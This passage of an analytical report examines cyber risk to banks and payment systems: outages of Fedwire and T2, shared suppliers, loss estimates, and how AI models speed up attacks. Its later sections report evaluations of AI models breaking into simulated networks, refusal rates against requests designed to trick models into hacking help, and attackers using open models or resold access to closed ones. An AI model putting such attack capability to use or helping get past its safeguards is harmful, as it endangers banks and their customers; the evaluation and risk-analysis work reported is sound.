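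- The largest banks with ample reserves simply used them.

During normal business hours on the first day, banks that had received less money also sent significantly less to other banks. But the Fed kept Fedwire open into the evening, and these banks caught up enough that the drop in their payments over the whole day was just short of statistically significant.

This case is the best evidence that a cyberattack can cause a cash shortage at banks it did not directly affect, but it is much weaker evidence about an attack on a giant bank. The five busiest banks each send about 10 percent of Fedwire payments on average, roughly 14 times the combined share of all the banks in this case. A bank that size could hardly enter all its payments by hand or phone them in, but it might be better prepared. Kotidis and Schreft's published article reports that large banks performed better, although their working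 paper had found that size made no difference.

### When the payment system itself stops

Fedwire worked throughout the attack on the supplier, so banks could reach it by other routes and the Fed could keep it open late. Neither workaround is possible if the central system itself fails.

The euro area's equivalent is T2, which replaced TARGET2 in 2023. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*, 951 institutions and 69 other systems used it directly for payments at the end of that year. Those systems included 31 for retail payments, 18 for settling securities trades and 14 clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade and guarantees the trade if either fails to pay. A fault in T2 can therefore stop salaries, bond trades and payments to clearing houses at once, and banks have no second central bank system to switch to.

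Some payment systems are hard to replace because they greatly reduce the cash banks need. In the three-bank example, each bank owes 100 and expects 100, so a system that cancelled the debts against each other would settle all 300 without moving any reserves. CHIPS, a private US payment system, and CLS, which settles currency trades, both work on this principle. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that if both systems stopped and banks sent every payment through Fedwire instead, the extra payments would average about three times the banks' daily reserves. Banks might therefore not have enough cash to make the switch.

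Custody has the same weakness. A pension fund whose custodian is offline still owns its bonds but may be unable to sell or borrow against them. It can't quickly move to another custodian, because the offline one would have to transfer the bonds.

Large payment systems have failed several times since 2020:

| System | Attack or fault | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TARGET2, October 2020 | Fault | Down for 10 to 11 hours |
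| Fedwire, February 2021 | Fault | Down for about 3 hours |
| Bank of England settlement system, 2023 | Fault | Disrupted large sterling payments |
| Central Bank of Lesotho, December 2023 | Attack | Domestic banks could not make transactions |
| T2 and T2S, February 2025 | Fault | Down for 8 to 10 hours |

The only attack in the table, in Lesotho, was on the smallest system. The IMF cited it in its 2024 blog post as having disrupted a national payment system. Adrian and colleagues point to the Bank of England and 2025 euro outages as evidence that operational problems can spill into core markets. Both outages resulted from faults, so they are evidence of what happens when payments stop, but not of how likely an attacker is to stop them.

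The 2020 outage began with a software defect in a network device, according to Mondo Visione's *ECB Announces Independent Review Of Payments System Outage* (2020). The backup site then failed to start, according to Finextra's *ECB told to fix crisis management, comms and disaster recovery*. Banks across the euro area could not process transactions or transfer cash, and the amount they placed in the European Central Bank's overnight deposit facility fell by €416 billion. The banks still had this money but couldn't move it. The ECB (2021) counted five major IT incidents in its payment services in 2020, none of them cyber-related.

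Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) gives the fullest account of the 2025 outage. On 27 February, the securities settlement system T2S went down shortly after 8 a.m., and T2 followed about two hours later. Technicians suspected an error in their shared database. They held off switching to the backup because that would have copied the error across.

A piece of storage hardware and its backup had failed at the same time, which the ECB reports the manufacturer considered unprecedented. Staff identified the problem only in the afternoon, and settlement resumed at 6 p.m. The ECB puts the outage at about 10 hours for T2 and 8 for T2S. The start times in *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, suggest instead that T2S was down longer than T2.

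At 11.30 a.m., central banks had opened an emergency channel for critical payments, but staff had to enter each one by hand. According to Reuters, a few dozen payments went through, while T2 and T2S normally handle hundreds of thousands a day. More than 15,000 people in Greece received their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria received their salaries and pensions late. A Dutch broker said some clients had to pay interest on loans that never reached them.

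The outage also made it harder to borrow. Banks need T2S to deliver bonds as collateral and T2 to receive the cash, and the ECB acknowledges that losing both caused problems with moving collateral. In the three-bank example, a loan from the central bank solves the problem, but if the central bank's own systems are down, it may be unable to make that loan when several banks need it.

A payment system can meet its annual availability target even in a year with major outages. T2 was technically available 99.8 percent of the time in 2025, above its target of 99.7 percent, despite the February outage and another major incident in November. The same software update caused two more outages in June and July 2026, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026).

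### From stopped payments to failed trades

A ransomware attack on 8 November 2023 prevented the US arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), China's largest bank, from clearing trades in US government bonds, known as Treasuries. Barbosa and colleagues say this temporarily disrupted Treasury trading, and they mark the attack on a chart of trades that failed to settle. The only other event they mark is the US banking turmoil of March 2023, so failed trades can presumably increase without an attack.

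A bond trade fails if the buyer does not receive the bonds on time. Suppose a hedge fund sells $50 million of Treasuries to a dealer, who has already sold the same bonds to an insurer. If an attack stops the fund's clearing firm from delivering them, the dealer can't deliver them either. Two trades totaling $100 million then fail over the same $50 million of bonds, so the total value of failed trades can overstate the value of the undelivered bonds.

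The buyers lose no money, because they keep their cash until the bonds arrive. But the hedge fund was expecting $50 million, perhaps to repay a loan that day, and must now borrow the money or sell other assets.

The February 2025 outage significantly increased the number and value of failed securities trades in Europe, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on treatment of settlement fails* (2025). Regulators did not expect the usual penalties for trades that failed that day or the next, since the traders were not to blame. In January 2023, an attack on the trading software company ION forced several European and US banks and brokers to process trades by hand. One broker, StoneX, was slower to clear and execute trades because it could not run its payment checks, according to Kotidis and Schreft.

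An attack can also move prices without stopping any payments. In January 2024, hackers took over the social media account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and falsely announced that it had approved a bitcoin fund. Barbosa and colleagues note that this made the market more volatile.

### How markets could make it worse

Failed trades are mostly a nuisance while prices are stable, but they become more dangerous when prices are falling, because many investors then have to pay margin (cash that a clearing house collects to cover possible losses).

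Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of bond futures, contracts whose value rises and falls with bond prices. Their price falls by 2 percent, and the clearing house demands $20 million in margin the same day. The fund has the money, but its bank can't send it. If the clearing house declares a default and sells the fund's contracts, the sale might push the price down by another 1 percent. Investors who hold $20 billion of the same contracts would then owe $200 million more in margin, ten times the payment the fund missed.

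Some of those investors may have to sell bonds or shares to raise the cash, which lowers prices again and reduces the capital of banks that hold similar assets.

A clearing house that knew about the outage would probably give the fund more time, because a forced sale would hurt its other members. But it also has to pay the gains on the other side of each contract, so it can't wait indefinitely. Margin calls were among the few payments central banks let through the emergency channel in February 2025, which shows they take this risk seriously.

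Exchanges can halt trading to stop a fall in prices, but a halt also keeps investors from selling shares to raise cash. An investor who needs $10 million by the afternoon may sell bonds instead, so the selling moves to markets that are still open. If trading stops because of an attack, investors also don't know what their holdings are worth, and lenders may ask for more collateral or refuse to lend against those holdings.

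None of the cases described here set off such a spiral. The central systems were back within a day, and the multiday attack on the supplier affected only a small share of payments. Banks also had plenty of cash. According to the ECB, euro area banks together still held about €2.5 trillion more than they needed, on average, in December 2025. A bank with cash to spare can usually wait a few hours for a late payment without delaying its own.

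A serious attack might take longer to fix than a fault. Once engineers find a broken component, they can replace it or switch to another site. After an attack, they also have to make sure the intruder is gone and the backups are clean. The supplier that Kotidis and Schreft studied had to check its systems for malware before reconnecting its customers, and restored service to many of them only on the last day.

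Attackers can also choose when to strike, as Eisenbach (2025) points out, whereas a hardware fault is as likely on a quiet day as on a busy one. The 2025 outage happened the day before many public-sector workers, pensioners and welfare recipients in the euro area were due to be paid. Staff worked through the night to clear most of the backlog. Alistair Milne, a finance professor at Loughborough University, told Reuters that if the outage had lasted until Friday, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived.

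## Why many institutions could fail together

Contagion is the spread of trouble from one bank to the next through stopped payments. A common-mode failure disrupts several banks at once because they depend on the same component or supplier.

One incident can involve both common-mode failure and contagion. The attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied cut more than 50 banks off from their usual link to Fedwire at once, which was a common-mode failure. Incoming payments then fell at banks that did not use the affected supplier, which was contagion. Holding more cash can help a bank guard against contagion, but it does not keep the bank's own software running.

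### Ten banks with one shared component

Suppose that each of ten banks has a 1 percent chance of a severe outage in any year, and that an outage at one bank doesn't make an outage at another more likely. The chance that all ten have one in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. Even five or more banks would have outages in the same year only about once in 40 million years.

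Now suppose all ten banks run the same payment software, which has a 0.5 percent chance each year of failing at all of them at once. Each bank also has a separate 0.5 percent chance of its own outage, so its total risk is still about 1 percent.

| | Independent outages | One shared component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of an outage at a given bank | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of bank outages a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
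| Years with at least one outage | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| All ten banks down together | Practically never | Once in 200 years |

A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would find no difference between the two groups. Past records could be misleading, because the banks that share software have more years without any outage and so look safer until the software fails.

A joint failure also leaves fewer banks able to help. Suppose there are ten banks like the small one described earlier, each with 15 in liquid assets. If an outage leads customers of one bank to withdraw 20, that bank is 5 short and can borrow from the other nine, which hold 135 in total. If the same happens at all ten, customers want 200 but the banks hold only 150, and only the central bank can lend them the missing 50.

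The second case assumes that customers take their money out of all ten banks, perhaps to buy government bonds, but they might not. Someone whose bank is offline has good reason to move to a working rival, but less if the rival is offline too. Customers may also forgive their bank more easily when a supplier is clearly at fault.

Sharing a supplier can still make sense for each bank. If the common software reduced a bank's total risk from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, the bank would be right to buy it, even though all ten banks would still go down together once in 200 years. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that outside suppliers can make financial firms more resilient. But a bank has little reason to consider the harm a joint outage would do to everyone else. Adelmann and colleagues expect banks to spend too little on security for the same reason.

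### Shared technology and shared providers

In their June paper, Adrian and colleagues distinguish between using the same technology and depending on the same provider.

Banks share a technology when each runs its own copy of the same software, such as an operating system or a free software library. A flaw in that software is present at every bank, but an attacker still has to break into each one, and each bank can install the repair itself. If 100 banks have the flaw and 60 repair it before the attackers arrive, at most 40 are hit. Adrian and colleagues worry about AI mainly because it gives banks less time to make those repairs.

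When one company, such as a cloud provider, runs a service for several banks, a single break-in or mistake there can stop all of them. The banks can't fix the problem themselves, so they can only wait or switch to a backup, if they have one.

The two can overlap. A software company that sends automatic updates to its clients' own computers can break all those computers at once, even though each client runs a separate copy of the software.

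Finance also relies on the same underlying infrastructure as energy, telecommunications and public services, as the IMF noted in the May article. Two banks with different software and different cloud companies may still need the same power grid and telephone network. Backup arrangements often need them as well. The banks that lost their Fedwire link could phone in payments, which would have been impossible if the attack had also disabled the phones.

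### How much the largest institutions share

More than half of the IT suppliers to the world's most systemically important banks serve at least two of those banks, according to Barbosa and colleagues. The share is about 25 percent for suppliers to major asset managers and 20 percent for suppliers to major insurers. The banks are those on the Financial Stability Board's 2023 list. According to its annex, the IMF looked at 25 insurers and 30 asset managers, and "IT suppliers" covers everything from software and data processing to computer peripherals.

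These figures show that banks often share suppliers, but they are a poor measure of danger because they don't reflect what each supplier provides. A company that sells keyboards to two banks counts as much as one that runs two banks' payment systems. The chapter's chart also groups together all suppliers that serve five or more of the banks, so it doesn't show whether a supplier serves five of them or all of them.

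The true overlap is probably larger. The data come from public information collected by the company FactSet, and the IMF says this information may be incomplete. A supplier with one bank and one insurer as clients does not count as shared, because the IMF looked at each type of institution separately. Free software with no commercial supplier presumably does not appear in the data.

The IMF also found that roughly 50 to 60 percent of the IT suppliers serve financial firms across borders. A national supervisor may therefore have little authority over a company that its banks depend on.

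Nearly all major US financial institutions rely on many of the same critical services, such as those of cloud and cybersecurity companies, according to *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025). Lee, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, built an index of cyber vulnerability across the financial system and traced most of the vulnerability to a small number of very large firms, including Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple. These four also had the most recorded software flaws, though that is to be expected of companies with so many products and so many people examining them.

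Evidence conflicts on whether these suppliers are less secure than their clients. Chang and colleagues used scores from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, to class firms as high-risk if they had both weak security and high exposure to attack. About 55 percent of the suppliers whose failure could hurt many clients at once were high-risk, compared with 27 percent of the 100 largest US banks and 42 percent of the 100 largest other financial institutions. But the IMF, using Bitsight's ratings, found that suppliers to the most important banks were more secure than the banks themselves.

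Both findings could be right. CyberCube's exposure score rises with a company's size and the threats it faces, so a supplier can be high-risk partly because it is popular. Bitsight's ratings mainly measure how well a company protects itself. CyberCube's approach is arguably more relevant to common-mode failure, because even a well-defended supplier may be the most likely to fail if attackers try to break into it every day.

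### Finding dependencies that contracts don't show

A bank usually knows its own suppliers but may not know who supplies them. Consider three banks that seem to have spread their risk:

| Bank | Core banking software | Cloud company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Supplier P | X |
| B | Supplier Q | Y |
| C | Supplier R | X |

If supplier Q runs its software on cloud company X's servers, all three banks depend on X, including bank B, which appears to be safe from a failure there. Bank B's contracts with Q and Y may not reveal this dependence.

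Adelmann and colleagues recommended in 2020 that authorities draw a "cyber map" of such connections, showing which institutions, suppliers and technologies the financial system relies on and how they are linked. Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, began its map with the basic functions of the financial sector. The authorities then identified the critical infrastructure and information systems behind each function, and sector agencies added detail. Norwegian authorities use the map in supervision and financial stability analysis.

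Brauchle, Göbel and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Mapping the Financial System*, likewise argue that policymakers have to understand how the cyber and financial networks connect before they can find the weak points. A detailed map is slow and expensive to make, and it goes out of date as banks change suppliers. Adelmann and colleagues found that simpler maps, which leave out anything below a certain size, were still useful. Six years later, Adrian and colleagues wrote that monitoring of critical dependencies was still at an early stage, with few standard measures and uneven coverage between countries.

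### What happened when shared systems failed

A hidden dependency much like bank B's caused outages at about 60 US credit unions (lenders owned by their depositors) in late 2023. Some of them used FedComp for core processing, the system that tracks customers' accounts. FedComp had moved its hosting to Ongoing Operations in 2013. On 26 November 2023, Ongoing Operations, which is owned by the credit union technology firm Trellance, discovered a ransomware attack.

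Eight days later, many of the credit unions were still not fully operational, according to CU Times' *Days Into Ransomware Attack, Many CUs Remain ‘Non-Operational’* (2023). It quotes security expert Kevin Beaumont as saying that a networking product on FedComp's platform had gone without updates since May and that the disruption affected millions of Americans. His estimate of millions seems high, since CU Times (2023) later reported that the head of the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which regulates credit unions, described all those hit by the FedComp outage as small.

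All the credit unions were working again by 12 December, more than two weeks after the attack came to light. The NCUA said then that the credit unions had enough liquidity to meet members' needs and that members could access their money and use cash machines, according to The Record's *Credit union operations restored after tech supplier ransomware attack*.

The credit union outage is probably the best real test of whether a joint outage leads to a joint run, and there was no sign of one. The result is reassuring because the outage lasted much longer than the failures of large payment systems. But many of the credit unions had found other ways to give members access to their money, and federal insurance covered the deposits. The NCUA gave no deposit figures, so some members may have left unnoticed. A two-week outage at 60 large banks with uninsured corporate deposits would be a much harsher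 test.

Other shared failures disrupted companies more than they drained funds from banks. In 2017, attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to accounting software, and it spread to many firms in several countries. Research by Crosignani and others, cited by Chang and colleagues, found that most of the disruption further down the supply chain was at firms outside finance. Those firms used up cash and drew on their credit lines, which are loans a bank has promised to make on request.

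When a company draws on its credit line, the bank loses cash, much as it does when a depositor withdraws money. If companies draw 5 from the small bank in the example, its liquid assets fall from 15 to 10, its loans rise from 85 to 90, and its capital does not change. NotPetya shows that banks can face a demand for cash even when their own systems are untouched. The attack did not lead to a banking crisis, but the demand for cash would be larger if an attack hit many more of a bank's borrowers at once.

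Data theft can also affect thousands of firms. Attackers who exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit stole data from more than 2,000 organisations, including many financial institutions. Chang and colleagues cite an estimated total cost of more than $10 billion. In 2020, an update from the software company SolarWinds exposed thousands of its customers to a possible attack. In both cases the victims' systems generally kept working, so customers of the affected banks had little reason to fear losing access to their money.

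Institutions can fail together without an attack. Adelmann and colleagues mention a 2019 Google Cloud outage that affected large parts of the digital economy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Chang and colleagues cite it as an example of a single point of failure that can cascade across institutions. It did not cause a bank run, but it showed that an automatic update can break many separate copies of a product at once and that a security product can become the common weakness.

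The attack on the Fedwire supplier is the only shared failure described so far for which a cash shortage at banks has been measured in detail. Even in that case, the banks could borrow or use their reserves.

Investigators have to trace outages to the same fault before they can call them a common-mode failure, because several outages can happen close together by chance. If 4,000 banks each had an independent 1 percent chance of a severe outage in a year, about 40 would have one. Two or more of those outages would begin in the same week about nine times that year.

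### What the IMF's loss estimate leaves out

The IMF's estimate of a $2.5 billion extreme loss does not measure the total that many firms might lose together, because the model uses only the largest loss in each country and year.

Suppose that a supplier's failure costs ten banks $300 million each, or $3 billion in total. The next year, one bank loses $400 million and the others lose nothing. The IMF's method would record $300 million for the first year and $400 million for the second, so the second would look worse, even though the first would be far more dangerous to the financial system.

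MOVEit shows how much this method can miss. A total cost of $10 billion is four times the IMF's extreme loss, but spread over 2,000 organisations it averages $5 million each. The attack happened in 2023, after the period the IMF's model covers, but the same method applied to that year would count only the largest single loss in each country.

The IMF's earlier evidence on shared suppliers shows how correlated failures could happen, but not how often they would happen or how much they would cost. This gap matters because the May article is mainly concerned with correlated failures.

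### Estimates of losses at many firms

Bouveret's 2018 model adds up losses across the financial sector. Adelmann and colleagues cite its estimate that total losses would exceed $147 billion, or 14 percent of banks' net income, in one year out of twenty. If attacks were twice as frequent as in the worst year on record, that figure would rise to $352 billion.

But the attacks in his model are independent, so small losses partly offset large ones, and the one-in-twenty-year total loss is only about 1.5 times the annual average. Doubling the number of attacks raises losses every year, but it does not represent a single attack that hits hundreds of banks on the same day.

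Chang and colleagues used CyberCube's software to simulate a year of cyber losses 50,000 times for the 100 largest US banks and the 100 largest other financial institutions. The simulations included both routine incidents, which strike firms one at a time, and catastrophes at suppliers that many of the firms share.

At the 99.9th percentile, a level that only 50 of 50,000 simulated years exceed, losses from the catastrophes were up to about 60 times as large as those from routine incidents. Most of the losses came from interrupted business rather than from stolen data or ransoms.

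For routine incidents, the 99th percentile loss was 0.41 percent of annual revenue for banks and 0.20 percent for the other institutions. If the multiple of 60 applies to the banks' figure, a catastrophe could cost them about 25 percent of a year's revenue. This estimate is rough because the multiple and the banks' figure may not refer to the same percentile. A bank that keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit would lose a full year's profit. Most banks could survive that loss, but it would be serious if all of them suffered it at once.

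The simulation does not include any later spread of losses between institutions, further disruption at important parts of the financial system, or market panic. Chang and colleagues also could not observe how well each institution would cope with an outage. Losses would be smaller with good backups and larger if there were a run.

Investors have already risked money on CyberCube's model through the first cyber catastrophe bonds in 2023. These bonds work like insurance, with investors bearing the loss if a cyber catastrophe occurs. But no catastrophe as large as those in the simulations has happened, so nobody can check the model's most extreme results against experience.

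The rating agency Fitch used CyberCube's model on a much wider group of 4,900 US banks. Fitch concluded that banks could withstand the average modelled loss but faced material risks from the most extreme events, according to Banking Exchange's *‘Systemic’ Cyberattack Presents Real Risk for US Banks*. Chang and colleagues also relied on CyberCube's model, so the agreement between the two analyses is weaker evidence than if they had used separate models.

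The largest figure comes from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which put the cost of a hypothetical major attack on payment systems at $3.5 trillion, according to CashEssentials' *Major cyber attack on payments systems could cost 3.5 trillion*. This is a cost to the whole economy, so it cannot be compared with banks' capital.

### An estimate from share prices

In *CyRISK*, Eling, Haeusle and colleagues (2026) estimated how much capital 302 listed banks would lack if a cyber crisis and a market crash happened at the same time. The study covered October 2016 to August 2025 and did not use loss records.

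The researchers start with a fund that holds shares in cybersecurity companies. These companies should gain business when cyber threats get worse, so the researchers treat a rise in the fund, after allowing for the market as a whole, as a sign of greater danger. They measured how each bank's shares moved with the fund over the previous 252 trading days. A bank has a positive "cyber beta" if its shares tend to fall when the fund rises.

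The next step turns a fall in share prices into a shortage of capital:

shortfall = k × (D + W) − W

D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares after the crisis, and k is the capital ratio the bank should have, here 8 percent. Take a bank with debts of 900 and shares worth 100. If a market crash reduces the shares to 60, the bank should have capital of 8 percent of 960, or 76.8, so it is 16.8 short. If a cyber crisis at the same time reduces the shares to 54, the shortfall is 22.3, of which 5.5 is due to cyber risk.

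The cyber part of the shortfall across all the banks averaged $110 billion a year from 2016 to 2024. It peaked at $310 billion in 2021, about a quarter of the shortfall from a market crash alone. Eling and colleagues conclude that stress tests without cyber risk understate the capital banks need by 2 to 26 percent, depending on the year.

Two checks support the method. The fund tended to rise after periods with more recorded cyber incidents, as it should if it tracks the threat. After New York introduced strict cybersecurity rules for banks in 2017, the cyber betas of the banks they covered fell by 0.070 relative to other banks.

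The betas are less convincing. They average 0.063, so a 10 percent rise in the fund goes with a fall of only about 0.6 percent in a typical bank's shares. They also vary so widely that, if they follow a bell curve, about 40 percent are negative. Several large US banks have negative betas, meaning their shares tend to rise when the measured cyber threat does. Eling and colleagues suggest that investors may see these banks as better protected. Investors who sell bank shares to buy technology shares would also produce a positive beta, even if they were not thinking about cyberattacks.

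Sumitomo Mitsui, Deutsche Bank, Santander, BBVA and NatWest account for more than 80 percent of the cyber shortfall. If this estimate is right, supervisors could concentrate on a few institutions. However, such a concentrated shortfall is hard to reconcile with the evidence on suppliers, which suggests that nearly all large banks depend on the same few companies.

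## What AI changes

Adrian and colleagues think the main danger of AI is that attackers can use familiar methods faster and against many institutions at once. In the May article, the IMF argued that attackers have the advantage because they can find and exploit a flaw faster than defenders can fix it.

### A race between attackers and repairs

Suppose 100 banks use the same software, and its maker announces a flaw together with a patch that fixes it. Banks need time to test the patch, so every 30 days half of the banks still exposed install it. The table shows how many banks are still exposed when attacks begin, and how many would be exposed if banks patched three times as fast.

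| Attack begins | Exposed if half patch every 30 days | Exposed if half patch every 10 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days after the announcement | 13 | Fewer than 1 |
| 30 days after | 50 | 13 |
| 5 days after | 89 | 71 |
| Same day | 100 | 100 |

If AI cuts attackers' preparation from 30 days to 5, the number of exposed banks rises from 50 to 89. Patching three times as fast only lowers it to 71. Banks would have to patch six times as fast to get back to 50, because attackers would be six times faster. Faster patching does not help against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit on or before the day it is disclosed.

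An exposed bank may still escape harm. Attackers have to get past its other defences and do enough damage to stop it from working, and a bank with good backups may recover within hours.

AI therefore mainly affects the last premise of the IMF's argument, the chance that many institutions fail together. It changes little about how deposits and capital respond, because a bank that cannot meet withdrawals faces the same problem whether a person or an AI model planned the attack.

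AI could influence depositors directly, for example through convincing fake news about a bank. Adrian and colleagues also expect market reactions and demands for cash to unfold faster than authorities are used to. They don't measure either effect.

### The evidence behind the claim

The IMF's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to Adrian and colleagues, it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in Anthropic's internal tests, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. If Anthropic's count is right, the software that banks share already contained many dangerous flaws, and the difficulty of finding them had protected banks.

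The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

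The simulated company was an easy target. It had no security staff to respond to the attack, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones, which presumably include most large banks.

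OpenAI soon had a similar model, GPT-5.5, which also completed the network attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The two models were less closely matched than they first seemed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research organisation, explains that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and that several tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

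Adrian and colleagues also cite data from the website Zero Day Clock on how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its public disclosure. The average time has fallen markedly in recent years, and a growing share of exploited flaws are zero-days.

This trend may look steeper than it is. If the website sorts flaws by year of disclosure, a flaw from 2018 has had eight years for a late first attack to raise the average, while one from early 2026 has had only a few months. The recent figures would then leave out slow attacks that have yet to happen, making both the average time to attack too short and the share of zero-days too high. AI also cannot explain the whole decline, because the data start in 2018 and AISI notes that even in 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

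Two other figures come from CrowdStrike, a security vendor. It reported that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89 percent between 2024 and 2025, and that attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the 89 percent depends on how well it recognises the use of AI, which may have improved over the year. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. Of the IMF's main pieces of evidence, AISI's tests are the least open to concerns about commercial interest.

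### Restricted access to the most capable models

One of the two buffers the IMF described in May was limited access to the most capable models. That began to change on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Protection now depends more on limiting what such models will do than on restricting who can use them.

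Safeguards stop most misuse, but not all. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI places tighter limits on accounts it considers risky. A complete attack also requires much more than a single answer.

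The abilities these safeguards restrict have grown quickly. In December, AISI (2026) described tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the one in April and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newest model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

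AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the test weakens one of the main reservations about the April results, that the model had beaten only a network with deliberate weaknesses.

Safeguards are less effective on open-weight models because anyone who downloads a model can remove them, and the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

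If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind the leading closed models, one as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. AISI and its US counterpart later found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, still trailed the leading closed US models.

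Open-weight models can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One attempt against each of 100 banks would therefore cost $8,500 with Opus and $119 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker who can afford thousands of attempts may need only a few to work.

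Attackers are already using such models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, which fits the IMF's argument.

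The first buffer was therefore much weaker in December than in May. Safeguards still limit most people's use of the strongest models, but attackers do not need those models to exploit flaws that banks have not fixed.

### The obscurity of banking software

The other buffer the IMF described was that closed, specialised financial software is harder to target than open-source code, which anyone can read. There is less evidence on whether this buffer has weakened.

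Adrian and colleagues write that advanced models can find flaws in old or specialised programs, including ones in programming languages that few human attackers know. But they also list AI's "more limited effectiveness" against bespoke systems as a mitigating factor. Both can be true, because an unfamiliar language no longer protects a program once an attacker has a copy, but the attacker still has to get one.

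Attackers who don't have a program's original code may still be able to work out what it does by reverse engineering the finished product. AISI's cyber tests include such tasks, but they do not show how well a model would perform on a bank's core systems, which may contain millions of lines of code that outsiders have never seen.

Tests suggest that the newest AI models can break into real products as well as simulations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

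The closest thing to a test on financial software uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Anthropic assembled 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and Epoch AI records a 100 percent success rate for Mythos Preview on this test. The result has little bearing on closed banking software, because the model had the contracts' code and every contract had a weakness that somebody had already found.

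Obscurity also protects banks less against a common-mode failure, in which the same flaw affects many banks at once, than against a single break-in. A program that one bank wrote for itself may be hard to attack, but it cannot cause a common-mode failure because no other bank runs it. When a hundred banks buy the same program from one supplier, an attacker who gets one copy can look for flaws that affect all of them.

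Attackers can also bypass a bank's specialised software by targeting the ordinary operating systems and networks it runs on, which the newest AI models have proved good at attacking. In the 2023 attack that disrupted about 60 credit unions, a security expert pointed to a weakness in a networking product, not in banking software.

Adrian and colleagues warn that emerging and developing economies rely more on small vendors for custom financial software, and that these vendors can be slow to issue patches. Attackers may find this software harder to study, but its flaws may stay unpatched for longer.

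### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them. Banks use it to protect customers' logins and to confirm that a payment instruction is genuine. Banks with different software suppliers may still rely on the same cryptographic method, so a weakness in it could expose all of them.

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

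This supports the IMF's concern about shared components. AI helped expose a weakness common to many otherwise different systems, and two companies found such weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too. The companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

A mathematical weakness is also harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw. An organisation has to replace the affected method everywhere it is used, and the organisations it communicates with have to support the replacement. The US standards agency NIST has already published standards for post-quantum methods, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect these methods because the methods rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several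 years from now.

In the announcement, the companies said nothing specific about banks. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much payment systems depend on the affected cryptography. They said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". A mathematical weakness may make an attack easier without making it practical.

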